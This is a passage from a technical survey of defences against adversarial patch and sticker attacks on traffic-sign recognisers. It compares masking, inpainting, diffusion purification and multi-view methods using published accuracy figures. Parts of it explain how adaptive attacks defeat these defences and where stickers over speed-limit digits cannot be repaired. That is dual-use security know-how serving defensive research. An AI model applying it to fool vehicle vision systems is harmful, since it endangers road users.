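Another early method, published by Hayes in 2018 as Digital Watermarking, uses the recogniser to find the patch. It computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the recogniser's loss, and masks dense clusters of influential pixels. In an unattacked image, the most influential pixels usually belong to the object, so the method can mask parts of the object. When Naseer and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, accuracy on unattacked images fell from 75.6% to 52.8%.

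In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, Chen and Wei (2023) tested three traffic-sign recognisers on GTSRB and found that saliency-based masking lowered clean accuracy by 1.5, 6.6 and 15.1 percentage points. LGS lowered it by at most 1.6 points, so the blackened outlines rarely changed the recognisers' answers on large, sharp crops.

LGS did much worse on street scenes from TT100K, a Chinese traffic-sign dataset. Against two of three attacks, it lowered the detector's mAP from 18 without a defense to 7, and from 25 to 10. Branches, railings and lettering also have sharp edges, and a small sign has few pixels to lose.

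### How adaptive attacks defeated the early methods

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) attacked LGS and saliency-based masking on ImageNet, using the same networks as the original papers. They first used attacks that ignored the defence, which reproduced most of the published robustness, and then attacks that took the defence into account. The table gives the share of attacked images that the network still classified correctly.

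| Defence and attack | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS, attack ignores it | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS, attack includes it | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Saliency masking, attack ignores it | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Saliency masking, attack includes it | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the picture, which makes the result more striking. For saliency masking, the team used the approximation of Athalye and colleagues and pretended in the backward pass that the defence did nothing. For LGS, they computed the gradient through the smoothing formula. In simplified form, for a single pixel, it is

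∂T/∂x = (1 − λg) − λx·∂g/∂x

The first term is the recogniser's gradient, weakened by the darkening. The second measures how changing the pixel alters the darkening. An attacker who uses both terms can search for a patch that fools the recogniser and is smooth enough to avoid being darkened. The attack worked even though the search for suspicious blocks has no useful gradient.

Naseer and colleagues had reported the opposite in their own adaptive test, where the attack succeeded on only 18% of images with LGS, compared with 88% without a defence. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes LGS as the most resistant of the methods compared. But the attack in Naseer's test may simply have been weak. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, also broke LGS, this time in front of an object detector on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.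 With LGS, the detector's mAP was 35.2 when the attack was designed without taking the defence into account and 15.9 when it was designed with the defence included, close to the 14.4 measured with no defence.

### Training a network to find patches

Later methods replaced the fixed rules with a segmenter, a network that labels each pixel as patch or not patch. The developers paste patches onto ordinary images, so they know which pixels each patch covers and can train the segmenter to identify them.

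That alone is not enough. Liu and colleagues trained a segmenter on about 50,000 attacked images, and under an adaptive attack with patches of 100 × 100 pixels the detector's mAP was 18.7, barely above the undefended 14.4. They then attacked the segmenter during its training. At each step they computed the patch P that made its output S differ most from the true mask,

max over P of BCE( S(x with P), M )

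and trained it to mark that patch as well. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. This stage needs neither labelled objects nor access to the detector, and it raised the mAP to 40.5.

The second addition, shape completion, fills gaps in the mask. Suppose the patch is an s × s pixel square. The program tries a square of that size in every position and counts the pixels, d, where the square and the segmenter's mask differ. Wherever d/s² ≤ γ, it adds the whole square to the mask. The true patch is one of the squares it tries, so the completed mask is certain to cover it if the segmenter got at most γs² pixels wrong. For a patch of 100 × 100 pixels and γ = 0.1, that allows 1,000 errors. If the size is unknown, the program tries several sizes and raises γ step by step until some square fits.

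Shape completion brought the mAP under adaptive attack to 44.0, compared with 49.0 on clean images. It guarantees that the patch is removed, but not that the recogniser can still identify the sign from what remains. Covering every plausible square hides little of a large street scene, but it could erase most of the markings on a small sign crop.

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) trains its segmenter in two stages. The first stage uses patches computed against the recogniser alone. Once the segmenter is reasonably good, the second stage uses patches computed through both networks, and a smooth curve replaces the yes-or-no threshold in the backward pass. Starting with the second stage would mislead the attack, because an untrained segmenter produces almost random gradients.

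On ImageNet, patches covering 2% of the picture reduced accuracy from 81.6% to 14.4%. PatchZero raised it to 75.6% against attacks that did not target the segmenter and to 55.5% against attacks that did. With the true mask, accuracy was 81.4%, so imperfect localisation caused nearly all of the remaining loss.

Even tiny gaps in the mask seem to matter. On satellite photographs, the segmenter found 99.8% of patch pixels under one attack and 98.8% under its adaptive version, yet accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.4%. Xu, Xiao and colleagues noticed that the missed pixels often lay along the patch border, so they widen every mask by a few pixels. The whole repair added only about 5 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

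Adversarial Pixel Masking, the method of Chiang, Chan and Wu, does not train on the true masks at all. Its mask network m multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1, and learns from the mistakes of the detector behind it:

min over ξ of E[ max over p of L( f( x′·m(x′; ξ); θ ), y ) ]

The inner step finds the patch p that does the most harm to the masked image. The outer step adjusts the mask network's weights ξ to limit that harm, while the detector's weights θ stay frozen. Training therefore needs the detector's gradients.

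With the frozen detector on COCO, the method raised mAP under attack from 26.1 to 46.8, and clean performance fell only from 52.3 to 52.0. On a smaller set of photographs of people, it reached 82.0 against an attack that left the undefended detector at 0.5, but clean performance fell from 87.4 to 83.0. The paper's headline figures for these photographs are better, such as 89.4 under the same attack, but the team also retrained the detector to get them. With the retrained detector, patches with a new position, size or shape lowered the score from 88.6 to between 81.0 and 82.5. The method also failed on some very small objects, which is a concern for distant signs.

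Few of these results involve real patches. Liu and colleagues used a public set of photographs of printed patches, training on most of them and testing on 138 others. The patches made the detector report the attacker's chosen object in 11 of the 138 without the defence and in 3 with it. Chiang, Chan and Wu tested their method on a pedestrian carrying a printed patch in the street. They write that it worked in most cases but give no count.

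Other attackers train their patches to keep working after partial removal, rather than to avoid removal. *Jujutsu* (2021), another saliency-based defence, was tested against patches trained to work even after the defence had masked 50% or 75% of them. More recent work addresses two further problems that matter for cars. *SpaNN* deals with several patches in one image, which is relevant because RP2 spreads its stickers over several parts of a sign. *PatchBlock* (2026) is designed for small processors built into devices.

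### What to put in the hole

The simplest filling is a single colour. Liu and colleagues use black, and Xu, Xiao and colleagues use the average colour of the dataset. Recognisers usually subtract that average from the image first, so pixels filled with it become zeros and add almost nothing to later calculations. Black pixels become large negative numbers, and the recogniser may treat the black rectangle as a real marking, much like the stickers Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign to fool a recogniser. Liu and colleagues suggest training the detector further on images with black blocks, but then the detector would no longer be frozen.

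LGS darkens pixels in proportion to their gradient rather than classifying each one as altered or unaltered. This does less damage to the image when the search picks the wrong region, but the smoother parts of a patch stay visible.

Inpainting is meant to restore what the patch covered. How much it helps depends on where the patch lies. In PatchZero's ImageNet test, filling the true mask with the average colour left accuracy only 0.2 points below clean accuracy, since a small patch at a random position mostly hides background. The choice of fill matters much more on signs. A recogniser classified 73.9% of attacked GTSRB signs correctly when Chen and Wei filled the marked region with black, and 92.9% when they used inpainting. They did not try an average colour, so part of the 19-point gap may come from the choice of black.

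### Localisation and inpainting together, tested on signs

Chen and Wei's method, Region Localizing and Inpainting Defense (RLID), finds the patch and paints over it in one system. An encoder of eight blocks turns the image into feature maps, which three decoders process. One decoder outlines the patch and learns to distinguish its edge from other edges in the image, which LGS cannot do. Another marks the patch's area, relying on an observation from earlier work that patches produce abnormally large values in a network's deeper layers.

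The third decoder does the inpainting. It begins by matching the marked region to a narrow ring around it:

T = ( (xₘ − μ(xₘ)) / σ(xₘ) )·σ(xₙ) + μ(xₙ)

Here xₘ is the marked region, slightly enlarged, xₙ is the ring, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation. For example, if the region has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 60, and the ring has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10, a value of 150 becomes 210. The region takes on the colour and contrast of its surroundings, and later layers then add the details. Taking the statistics from the whole image instead of the ring lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 87.4%, probably because the background has different colours from the sign.

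The localisation loss treats the two kinds of error separately:

L_hole = relu(Î − I) + α·relu(I − Î)

I is the true mask or outline, Î is the prediction, and relu sets negative numbers to zero. The first part penalises false alarms, the second penalises missed pixels, and α sets the balance between them. The patches usually cover less than 3% of the image, so a network trained with an ordinary loss could mark nothing and still get 97% of the pixels right.

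For the whole system, the training minimises

L = L₁ + λ_fm·L_fm + λ_gan·L_gan + λ_prl·L_prl

L₁ compares the repaired image with the clean original pixel by pixel. L_fm compares their features in a ready-made VGG19 network and gives deeper layers more weight, because the effect of a patch grows with depth. L_gan comes from a second network that learns to distinguish repaired images from real ones, and L_prl is the localisation loss for the area and the outline. Computing these terms does not require the protected recogniser's gradients, although Chen and Wei used its weights to generate attacked training images.

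Localisation is trained first, since a wrong mask would cause the wrong area to be painted over, and the parts are then trained in turn. Training everything at once worked less well. Inpainting needs detailed features, whereas training for localisation pushes the shared encoder towards yes-or-no values.

The experiments on GTSRB used only images of at least 90 × 90 pixels, 2,500 for training and 800 for testing, scaled to 256 × 256. They included three attacks. Meaningful Stickers takes an ordinary sticker and searches for the most harmful position. AdvP and LaVAN place a patch at a random position and compute its pattern. The table shows the percentage of signs classified correctly, with patches covering 5% of the image.

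| Recogniser | Attack | No defence | LGS | RLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 97.4 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| | Stickers | 29.5 | 52.3 | 83.9 |
| | AdvP | 45.1 | 83.6 | 92.9 |
| | LaVAN | 50.8 | 85.3 | 92.9 |
| Inception-v3 | None | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| | Stickers | 49.6 | 56.7 | 79.9 |
| | AdvP | 11.9 | 69.6 | 90.5 |
| | LaVAN | 2.1 | 63.6 | 88.6 |
| VGG19 | None | 97.0 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| | Stickers | 35.9 | 37.0 | 78.3 |
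| | AdvP | 19.4 | 64.2 | 89.5 |
| | LaVAN | 22.8 | 68.3 | 87.9 |

RLID raised average accuracy across the nine attacked cases from about 30% to 87% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 2 points. When the attacker computed a separate AdvP patch for every image, the undefended ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 2.4%, and RLID restored it to 91.3%.

These are the best results covered so far for removing patches from signs, but the test conditions were favourable. The training and test images came from the same attacks. A version trained on AdvP also worked against LaVAN, whose patches have a similar shape, but Chen and Wei write that the effect is "greatly reduced" when patches have unfamiliar shapes or smoother edges. They give no figures for this. The patches were also digital, so the tests did not cover printing, distance or changing light.

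The results for detection are much weaker. Chen and Wei cropped TT100K scenes around the signs and tested a YOLOv4 detector on 50 images. Its mAP was 89 on clean images and between 18 and 25 under attack. RLID raised it to 51 against stickers, 44 against AdvP and 45 against LaVAN, about half of the clean value. They attribute this to the larger images and the distracting background, and expect the method to work less well when the sign is small, as it is when a car first detects it.

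The adaptive test of RLID is hard to accept as it stands. When the attacks were adapted to the defence, ResNet-50 still classified 89.4% of signs correctly under AdvP and 88.0% under LaVAN. LGS kept 77.4% and 68.5% accuracy in the same test, although two other teams had already reduced its accuracy to almost zero on other images. The attack may therefore have been too weak to reveal much about RLID. One possible reason is that the usual approximation of the gradient assumes a repair barely changes the image, which is wrong inside a patch that RLID has just replaced. RLID consists almost entirely of ordinary network layers, so an attacker with its weights could compute the gradient through them directly.

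### When the patch covers the digits

Even locating a patch perfectly cannot recover a marking that the image no longer contains. Suppose someone sticks a patch over the first digit of a German 30 km/h sign. The segmenter marks the patch exactly, and the program removes every pixel of it. What remains is a red ring, a white field and a zero, which look the same on signs for 30, 50 and 80.

The visible part therefore gives no reason to prefer one digit over another:

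P(digit | visible part) = P(digit)

The right-hand side is how common each sign was in the training images. If the three signs were equally common, any guess would be right one time in three. If 50 were twice as common as each of the others, a network that always picks the most likely digit would draw a 5 every time. It would be right for half of these signs and wrong for every 30 sign.

A pixel-by-pixel loss such as L₁ can lead the network to draw a digit that is not among the candidates, because the best guess for each pixel is the colour that most candidates share. If the candidates are 3, 5 and 8, drawn with seven strokes as on a pocket calculator, all three have the top, middle, bottom and lower-right strokes. Two have the upper-left stroke, two have the upper-right one, and only the 8 has the lower-left one. A network that drew every stroke shared by at least two candidates would produce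 a 9.

A loss that rewards realistic images, such as L_gan, pushes the network to produce a clean 3, 5 or 8, but it adds no information about which digit is right. A diffusion model can regenerate the whole image, but it doesn't add that information either. SafeSign combines several views, but a sticker hides the same strokes from every angle, so the extra views don't identify the digit.

Filling in a missing digit with a realistic guess may be worse than leaving a visible gap. A recogniser that receives "_0" may have low confidence in any answer, and the system could then display nothing or wait for the next sign. If it receives a sharp "50", nothing in the image shows that the first digit was guessed. A safer design would pass the mask along with the repaired image and reject any reading that depends on inpainted digits. An attacker could still suppress the speed limit with any opaque sticker,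 but could not use the inpainting to replace it with a false one.

Some other signs are less fragile. A stop sign without its letters is still a red octagon, and no other common sign has that shape. But warning triangles, like speed limit signs, differ from one another only in the symbol inside.

The published averages reveal little about this problem. Xu, Xiao and colleagues list a patch that hides the main object as a common cause of failure, even when the segmenter finds the patch. In Chen and Wei's tests, a patch covering 5% of the image was about 57 pixels wide and could hide much of a digit, but the AdvP and LaVAN attacks placed patches at random. The Meaningful Stickers attack searched for harmful positions, and RLID did worst against it, with 78–84% correct compared with 88–93% for the other two attacks. Some of those stickers may have covered markings that no inpainting could restore,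 although ordinary stickers may also be harder to find. Testing patches placed only on the digits of speed-limit signs would separate the two explanations.

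## Regenerating the image with a generative model

Purification regenerates the whole image with a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary images look like. Unlike painting over a patch, this doesn't require finding the patch first. If the model can only produce ordinary images, the regenerated image should not contain the attacker's alteration. Recent methods mostly use diffusion models, the type of network behind many text-to-image programs. Most of these methods build on DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*.

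### Drowning the attack in noise

DiffPure first adds random noise to the camera image x:

xₜ = √a·x + √(1 − a)·e

Here e is noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for every pixel, and a sets how much of the image remains. At a = 1 the image is unchanged, and at a = 0 only noise is left. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, it predicts the noise ê in the current image, which also gives an estimate of the clean image:

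x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − a)·ê) / √a

The program moves part of the way towards this estimate and repeats the step. Developers train the model to predict the noise they have added to clean images. They need no attacked images and no access to the recogniser.

A common schedule adds the noise in up to 1,000 small steps. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Nie and colleagues usually stopped after a tenth of the schedule, where a is about 0.9. With pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), this multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. An invisible perturbation of 0.06 per pixel, or 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, shrinks to 0.057. This is less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, so the model removes most of the perturbation along with the noise.

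Black tape on white paint creates an edge of height 2. After the same step, the edge height is still 1.9, six times the standard deviation of the noise. A shadow that dims white paint from 200 to 86 on the 0–255 scale creates an edge of height 0.89, which shrinks to 0.85 and also stands out clearly from the noise. The model therefore restores the tape and the shadow as parts of the picture.

Comparing single pixels makes the method look better than it is, because a network that combines neighbouring pixels can recover a large shape even when the noise hides each individual pixel. For example, a sticker of 10 × 10 pixels provides 100 samples of the same colour, and averaging them reduces the noise from 0.32 to 0.03.

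More noise does not solve the problem. The contrast at the tape's edge falls to the size of the noise when 2√a = √(1 − a), which gives a = 0.2, after about 400 of the 1,000 portions. But the digits on a speed-limit sign are also black on white, so the noise obscures them just as much. The digits may even disappear first, because a stroke two pixels wide has fewer pixels to average than a large sticker.

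Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran into this dilemma in *DIFFender* when they tried DiffPure on photographs with patches. The patch remained when they stopped at 0.15 or 0.5 of the full schedule, and the picture's overall structure was lost at 0.7 and 0.9. If their model used the schedule described above, a was only about 0.08 at the halfway point. A black-to-white edge would then have shrunk to 0.56, against noise of 0.96, yet the patch still came back.

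Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. The proof holds for any two sets of images, so noise also brings the distributions of 30 km/h and 80 km/h signs closer together. They expect the right amount of noise to be enough to remove the attack but not so much that it destroys the content. Such a range exists for faint perturbations but may not exist for large stickers. They also warn that diffusion models are sensitive to colour and that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruption, which probably includes tinted light from a projector.

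### How better gradients changed the results

In its first tests, DiffPure seemed to work better than retraining. Nie and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, and allowed it to change each pixel by up to 8 levels. A recogniser behind DiffPure still classified 70.6% of the images correctly, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data.

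This claim is hard to test because an attacker who wants the exact gradient has to store the results of every denoising step, which can exceed a graphics card's memory. Earlier studies often used the approximation of Athalye and colleagues, which skips the defence in the backward pass. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. But its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

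*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) presents a simpler method. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can compute the gradient directly through this shortened version and use the result against the full defence. Lee and Kim combined this method with PGD+EOT, an attack that, in their tests, changed the image in 200 small steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws of the noise.

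DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.5% when the attack approximated the gradient by skipping the defence, 74.4% when it used the adjoint gradient, and 46.8% when it used the direct gradient. Retraining again did better: an adversarially trained network of the same design was 66.0% accurate under PGD, 19 points above DiffPure's lowest result.

The method in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) had worse results. It pulls each denoising step back towards the input image, which is meant to ease the dilemma by preserving more of the picture so that the method can add more noise. Lee and Kim tested it without the pull, with a pull that compares the images pixel by pixel, and with one that compares their local structure. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

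| Pull towards the input | Unattacked | Attack skips the defence | Attack uses direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| Pixel by pixel | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| Local structure | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

The three versions look equally robust under the weaker attack, but under the stronger one, each improvement in clean accuracy comes with a large loss of robustness. This is probably because the input contains the attack, so pulling the output toward the input brings some of the attack back.

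Lee and Kim also proposed a better defence, which purifies the image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and combines the predictions from ten runs. This raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to 55.8%. On ImageNet, with a smaller perturbation, it reached 42.2%, while the best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 39.1%.

The third dataset, SVHN, contains street photographs of house numbers, so it is the closest of the three to speed-limit signs. DiffPure classified 34.3% of the attacked images correctly and the improved version 49.7%, compared with 60.9% for adversarial training. The comparison is not exact because the adversarially trained networks were tested with AutoAttack instead of PGD+EOT. Still, purification trailed adversarial training by more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

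Combining the two approaches did not help either. In Lee and Kim's test, adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained recogniser lowered its accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with twice as many noise steps. Nie and colleagues had earlier reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained recogniser more robust.

Later studies have largely accepted the criticism. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) call the earlier evaluations of DiffPure unreliable because the adaptive attacks were weak. They train the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images back into the clean originals. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that purification does better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD+EOT. The PGD+EOT result matters more because a defence should be judged by its worst result. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based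 Adversarial Purification* (2024) also treats PGD+EOT as the hard case.

All these attacks could change every pixel, which someone with a sticker cannot do, so the percentages do not carry over directly to stickers.

### Using the diffusion model to find the patch

Kang and colleagues used DiffPure's failure on patches to locate them. When they added noise up to the halfway point and denoised the image several times, the background came back almost unchanged, but the patch region came out differently each time. They suggest that a patch is too complex, or too out of place, for a model trained on real photographs to reconstruct consistently.

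Their method, DIFFender, uses a text-guided diffusion model. It adds noise to the image and denoises it twice, once with a prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt. It repeats this three times and averages the differences between the two results:

M̂ = Binarize( (1/m)·Σ (xₐ − x_b) ), with m = 3

DIFFender binarizes the average into a mask of zeros and ones, smooths the mask, and widens it to reach slightly beyond the patch. The comparison needs only rough denoised images, so DIFFender predicts each one in a single step. It runs the full sequence of steps only in the second stage, when the same model inpaints the masked region.

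The prompts can also be tuned on eight attacked images. Tuning compares the recogniser's internal features for the repaired and the clean image, so developers need access to the recogniser, which the untuned version does not require.

Kang and colleagues tested DIFFender on ImageNet, on face recognition and in the physical world. They report that on ImageNet it was more robust than all eight other defences they tried, including DiffPure, LGS and Jedi. Their adaptive attack averaged over the random noise but used an approximate gradient. In Lee and Kim's test, that kind of gradient overstated DiffPure's accuracy by 35 points, so a direct gradient might lower DIFFender's results too.

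An extended version, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), argues that DIFFender is several times more efficient than DiffPure because it runs the slow restoration stage only when needed, and few images in practice contain a patch. That is true on average, but a car approaching a sign with a sticker would need the slow stage in frame after frame, when it has the least time.

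Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPAD*, locate the patch with a single diffusion run and no prompts. They shrink the image, use a diffusion model to restore it to full size and compare the result with the original. Patches computed by an attacker tend to be sensitive to changes of resolution, so they change more than the rest of the picture. Fu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the total change:

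‖x̂ − x′‖ ≤ 2ε·|A| + C

Here x′ is the attacked image, x̂ the restored one, |A| the patch's area and ε a limit on the strength of its pattern. C does not depend on the patch. The bound grows linearly with the area, and in the paper's measurements the best threshold for marking pixels also rose linearly with the restoration error. The program therefore sets the threshold from the error, marks the pixels that changed most and slides a window over them to find the patch.

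It then inpaints the marked region with the same diffusion model. At each denoising step, it blends the model's estimate x̂₀ with the camera image y:

x̃₀ = (M·y + η·x̂₀) / (M + η)

In this formula, M is 1 outside the patch and 0 inside it, and η is a weight that grows as the program removes the noise. Outside the patch, the program therefore gives the camera image the most weight at the start and gives the model's estimate more weight later. Inside the patch, it uses only the model's estimate. That estimate still depends on the surroundings, because the network processes the whole image at every step.

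DiffPAD assumes a single square patch, but RP2 uses several separate rectangles. The mathematical limit does not guarantee detection, because it only caps the change caused by shrinking and restoring the image, and a large patch may change very little. A plain black rectangle still looks like one afterward, so tape would probably be harder to find than a patch with fine texture. Fu and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods in image classification and face recognition, but they did not test on traffic signs.

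### Estimating the sign and the alteration together

*NAPPure* avoids the choice between treating the sticker as noise and cutting it out. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) note that ordinary purification treats every attack as something added to the clean image. Any alteration can be written this way mathematically, but a sticker adds so much that the altered image could have come from several different signs.

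In a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, a perturbation of 0.06 in every colour value has a total size of about 3.5, measured as the square root of the summed squares. A sticker of 7 × 7 pixels that turns white into black has a total size of 24. If a 3 differs from an 8 by two strokes of 10 pixels each, the distance between a clean 30 sign and a clean 80 sign is only about 15. A program that allows for changes as large as the sticker therefore cannot tell from the size of the change whether the original sign was a 30 or an 80.

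NAPPure therefore describes how the attack was made, x′ = f(x, ε), where x is the clean image and ε holds the details of the alteration. For blur, ε is the pattern by which neighbouring pixels are mixed. For a patch, it contains the pattern, position and size, and for distortion it records how far each pixel has moved. The program knows f but has to estimate both x and ε. It looks for the most probable combination:

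max over x, ε of log p(x) + log p(ε) + log p(x′ | x, ε)

In practice, it minimises

E‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁·φ(ε) + λ₂·‖x′ − f(x, ε)‖²

The first term measures how much the estimated clean image changes after noise σn is added and the diffusion model D removes it. A small change indicates that the image looks ordinary. The second term penalises large alterations. Without it, the program could treat any photograph as a patch covering the whole image. The third term requires the estimated clean image and the alteration to reproduce the camera image when combined.

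The program starts with x as the camera image and ε as no alteration, then improves them alternately, usually for 500 rounds. A patch's position and size are whole numbers and provide no useful gradient, so Nan and colleagues train a small network to imitate pasting a patch. They also train the diffusion model on the sign dataset, but do not retrain the recogniser.

The NAPPure tests used 512 GTSRB images and the GTSRB-CNN recogniser. The patch covered about 5% of the image, and the additive attack changed each pixel by up to 24 levels. A joint version of NAPPure includes all four types of alteration and does not require the type to be specified. The table gives the percentage of signs classified correctly.

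| Defence | Unattacked | Blur | Patch | Distortion | Additive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 57.4 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial training | 88.3–92.6 | 61.7 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 47.9 |
| DiffPure | 89.3 | 61.5 | 46.3 | 21.9 | 60.7 |
| NAPPure, type known | 93.4–94.5 | 86.9 | 74.2 | 51.4 | 83.2 |
| NAPPure, joint version | 93.8 | 76.2 | 57.2 | 37.4 | 66.4 |

Knowing the type of attack raises accuracy against patches by 17 percentage points, but a car would not have this information. When the attacker combined weaker forms of all four alterations, the joint version classified 54.5% of signs correctly, compared with 30.0% for DiffPure. NAPPure also works with patches of other sizes, reaching 85.2% accuracy with patches of 5 × 5 pixels and 68.0% with 9 × 9.

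The patch test favours NAPPure because every test patch was in the middle of the image, where the program begins its search. Patches elsewhere on the sign could be harder to find. The low score for adversarial training is surprising, because in the same comparison on CIFAR-10 it scored 76.4% against patches, almost the same as NAPPure's 76.8%. Hingun and colleagues had also found that adversarial training protected sign detectors well. The retrained recogniser in the GTSRB test may have been weak.

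The attack may also have been too weak. Nan and colleagues describe it as white-box and use APGD-CE, one of the attacks in the AutoAttack package, but they do not say how they computed gradients through 500 rounds of optimisation or whether they averaged over the random noise. Given Lee and Kim's results, 74% is best read as an upper estimate.

NAPPure cannot recover hidden digits either. Where the patch covers the sign, f(x, ε) contains only the patch's pattern, so the third term gives no information about the sign beneath it.

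The framework looks more promising for shadows, because the shadow's corners and darkening factor could serve as ε. Nan and colleagues did not build this version. They tested NAPPure only on digital images, which included signs but no printed stickers.

### Purifying in one step

The run time of diffusion purification grows with the number of denoising steps. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, report about 53 seconds per image for DiffPure and 43 for the guided method. A consistency model can replace the long sequence with one or a few steps. Developers train it to give the same output from every point on a denoising path:

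f(xₜ, t) = f(xₛ, s) for any two times t and s on the path

Since the path ends at a clean image, the network learns to jump there directly. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) cut the time to about 0.8 seconds this way, according to Huang and colleagues. Their own method, DBLP, takes about 0.2 seconds, or four frames from a camera that records 20 frames a second.

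An ordinary consistency model would learn to return to the image it started from, including any attack. During training, Huang and colleagues therefore add a computed perturbation along with the noise and require the network to return to the clean image. The perturbation's share of the training input varies with the noise level so that the network can later be used without being given the perturbation. They compute the perturbations against a particular recogniser, a ResNet-50, so the training needs the recogniser's gradients even though its weights stay frozen.

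On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 defended by DBLP correctly classified 78.2% of unattacked images and 75.6% of images that an attack had changed by up to 4 levels per pixel. Without a defence, it correctly classified 80.6% of unattacked images and almost none of the attacked ones. Huang and colleagues list these results next to an accuracy under attack of 42.2% for Lee and Kim's defence. However, Lee and Kim's defence was tested against PGD+EOT, and DBLP against ordinary PGD and AutoAttack, so the comparison does not establish which defence is more robust.

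The results on CIFAR-10 are more modest. When each pixel could change by up to a fixed amount, DBLP kept 58.4% accuracy, compared with 47.7% for Li and colleagues' method and 42.2% for DiffPure, but the best adversarially trained network kept 70.7%. DBLP did better than adversarial training against two other kinds of perturbation that neither had been trained on.

Huang and colleagues tested DBLP on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and faces, but not on stickers or traffic signs. One part of DBLP could even help preserve a sticker. To retain detail, DBLP extracts the edges of the attacked image at several levels of blur and uses them to guide the diffusion model. A sticker's outline is one of the strongest edges on a sign, so this would guide the model to keep it.

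The same shortcut does not carry over directly to NAPPure, which has to estimate the alteration as well as the clean image. Against patches on GTSRB, cutting the rounds from 1,000 to 500 raised its result from 60.7% to 74.2%, but cutting them further lowered it to 72.3% at 200 rounds and 63.5% at 100. Even 100 rounds require running the diffusion model and computing a gradient 100 times for each sign in each frame.

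## Rebuilding a sign from several views

Each repair described so far uses a single image. But a car photographs a sign many times as it approaches, and one frame may clearly show details that glare, blur or a projected spot hides in another. SafeSign, which Cao and colleagues published in September 2024, combines several images of a sign into one repaired image, which is then passed to a frozen recogniser.

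SafeSign is designed to defend against light-based attacks without retraining, new hardware or advance knowledge of the attack. Lasers, projectors and infrared lamps all disturb the sign's pattern, either in one region or across the whole surface, so SafeSign was trained on many kinds of artificial damage instead of copies of known attacks.

### Making damaged signs for training

Training starts with ordinary sign images. Eight kinds of transformation, including rotation, shearing and brightness changes, increase the number of images eightfold. The program crops each sign and scales it to 64 × 64 pixels.

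A U-Net then computes the damage. This is a network that takes in an image and puts out another of the same size. Its first half shrinks the image to a compact summary, its second half enlarges it again, and direct connections between the halves preserve fine detail. Here the output G(x) is a noise pattern for the sign x, and a mask B of zeros and ones determines where the noise goes:

x_adv = x + G(x)·B

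The training adjusts the U-Net so that a recogniser f, trained beforehand, makes as many mistakes as possible. It maximises

ℓ₂ = L( f(x + G(x)·B), y )

where y is the correct class and L the usual classification loss.

The masks consist of rectangular blocks, because the defender doesn't know where an attacker will aim. SafeSign uses masks with one, two, four and six dividing lines. One line splits the image into halves, two crossing lines split it into quarters, and six lines split it into sixteen blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. Sixteen blocks can be switched on and off in 65,536 ways, so training can only sample them.

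With ℓ₂ alone, the U-Net produced much the same noise for a sign every time. Cao and colleagues therefore added a diversity loss, which sums the mean absolute difference between every pair of noise patterns n₁, n₂, … for the same image:

ℓ₃ = Σ mean|nₚ − n_q|, over all pairs p ≠ q

The training maximises 0.5·ℓ₂ + 0.5·ℓ₃. Stronger noise also increases this sum, which is a weakness because doubling the strength of two patterns doubles the difference between them without making their shapes any less alike. The paper also does not explain how one U-Net produces several patterns for the same image, since a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output each time. Dropout may provide the variation.

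In a first trial on a Chinese dataset of 6,164 images in 58 classes, noise in one quarter of the sign lowered a recogniser's accuracy from 98.5% to about 57%. Repairing the images raised it to 97.2%.

### From several views to one image

The repair network takes R views, each a 64 × 64-pixel RGB image. Every view passes through its own feature extractor, which has three convolutional layers. The network then combines the results in two stages.

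Channel attention weighs the colours within each view. It averages each channel over the whole image, and three small layers turn these averages into a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel. The network then multiplies each channel by its weight. If a red laser line crosses the sign, for example, the red channel might get a weight of 0.2 and the other two 0.9. Because the weight applies to the whole channel, this also weakens the sign's red border where the laser didn't reach it.

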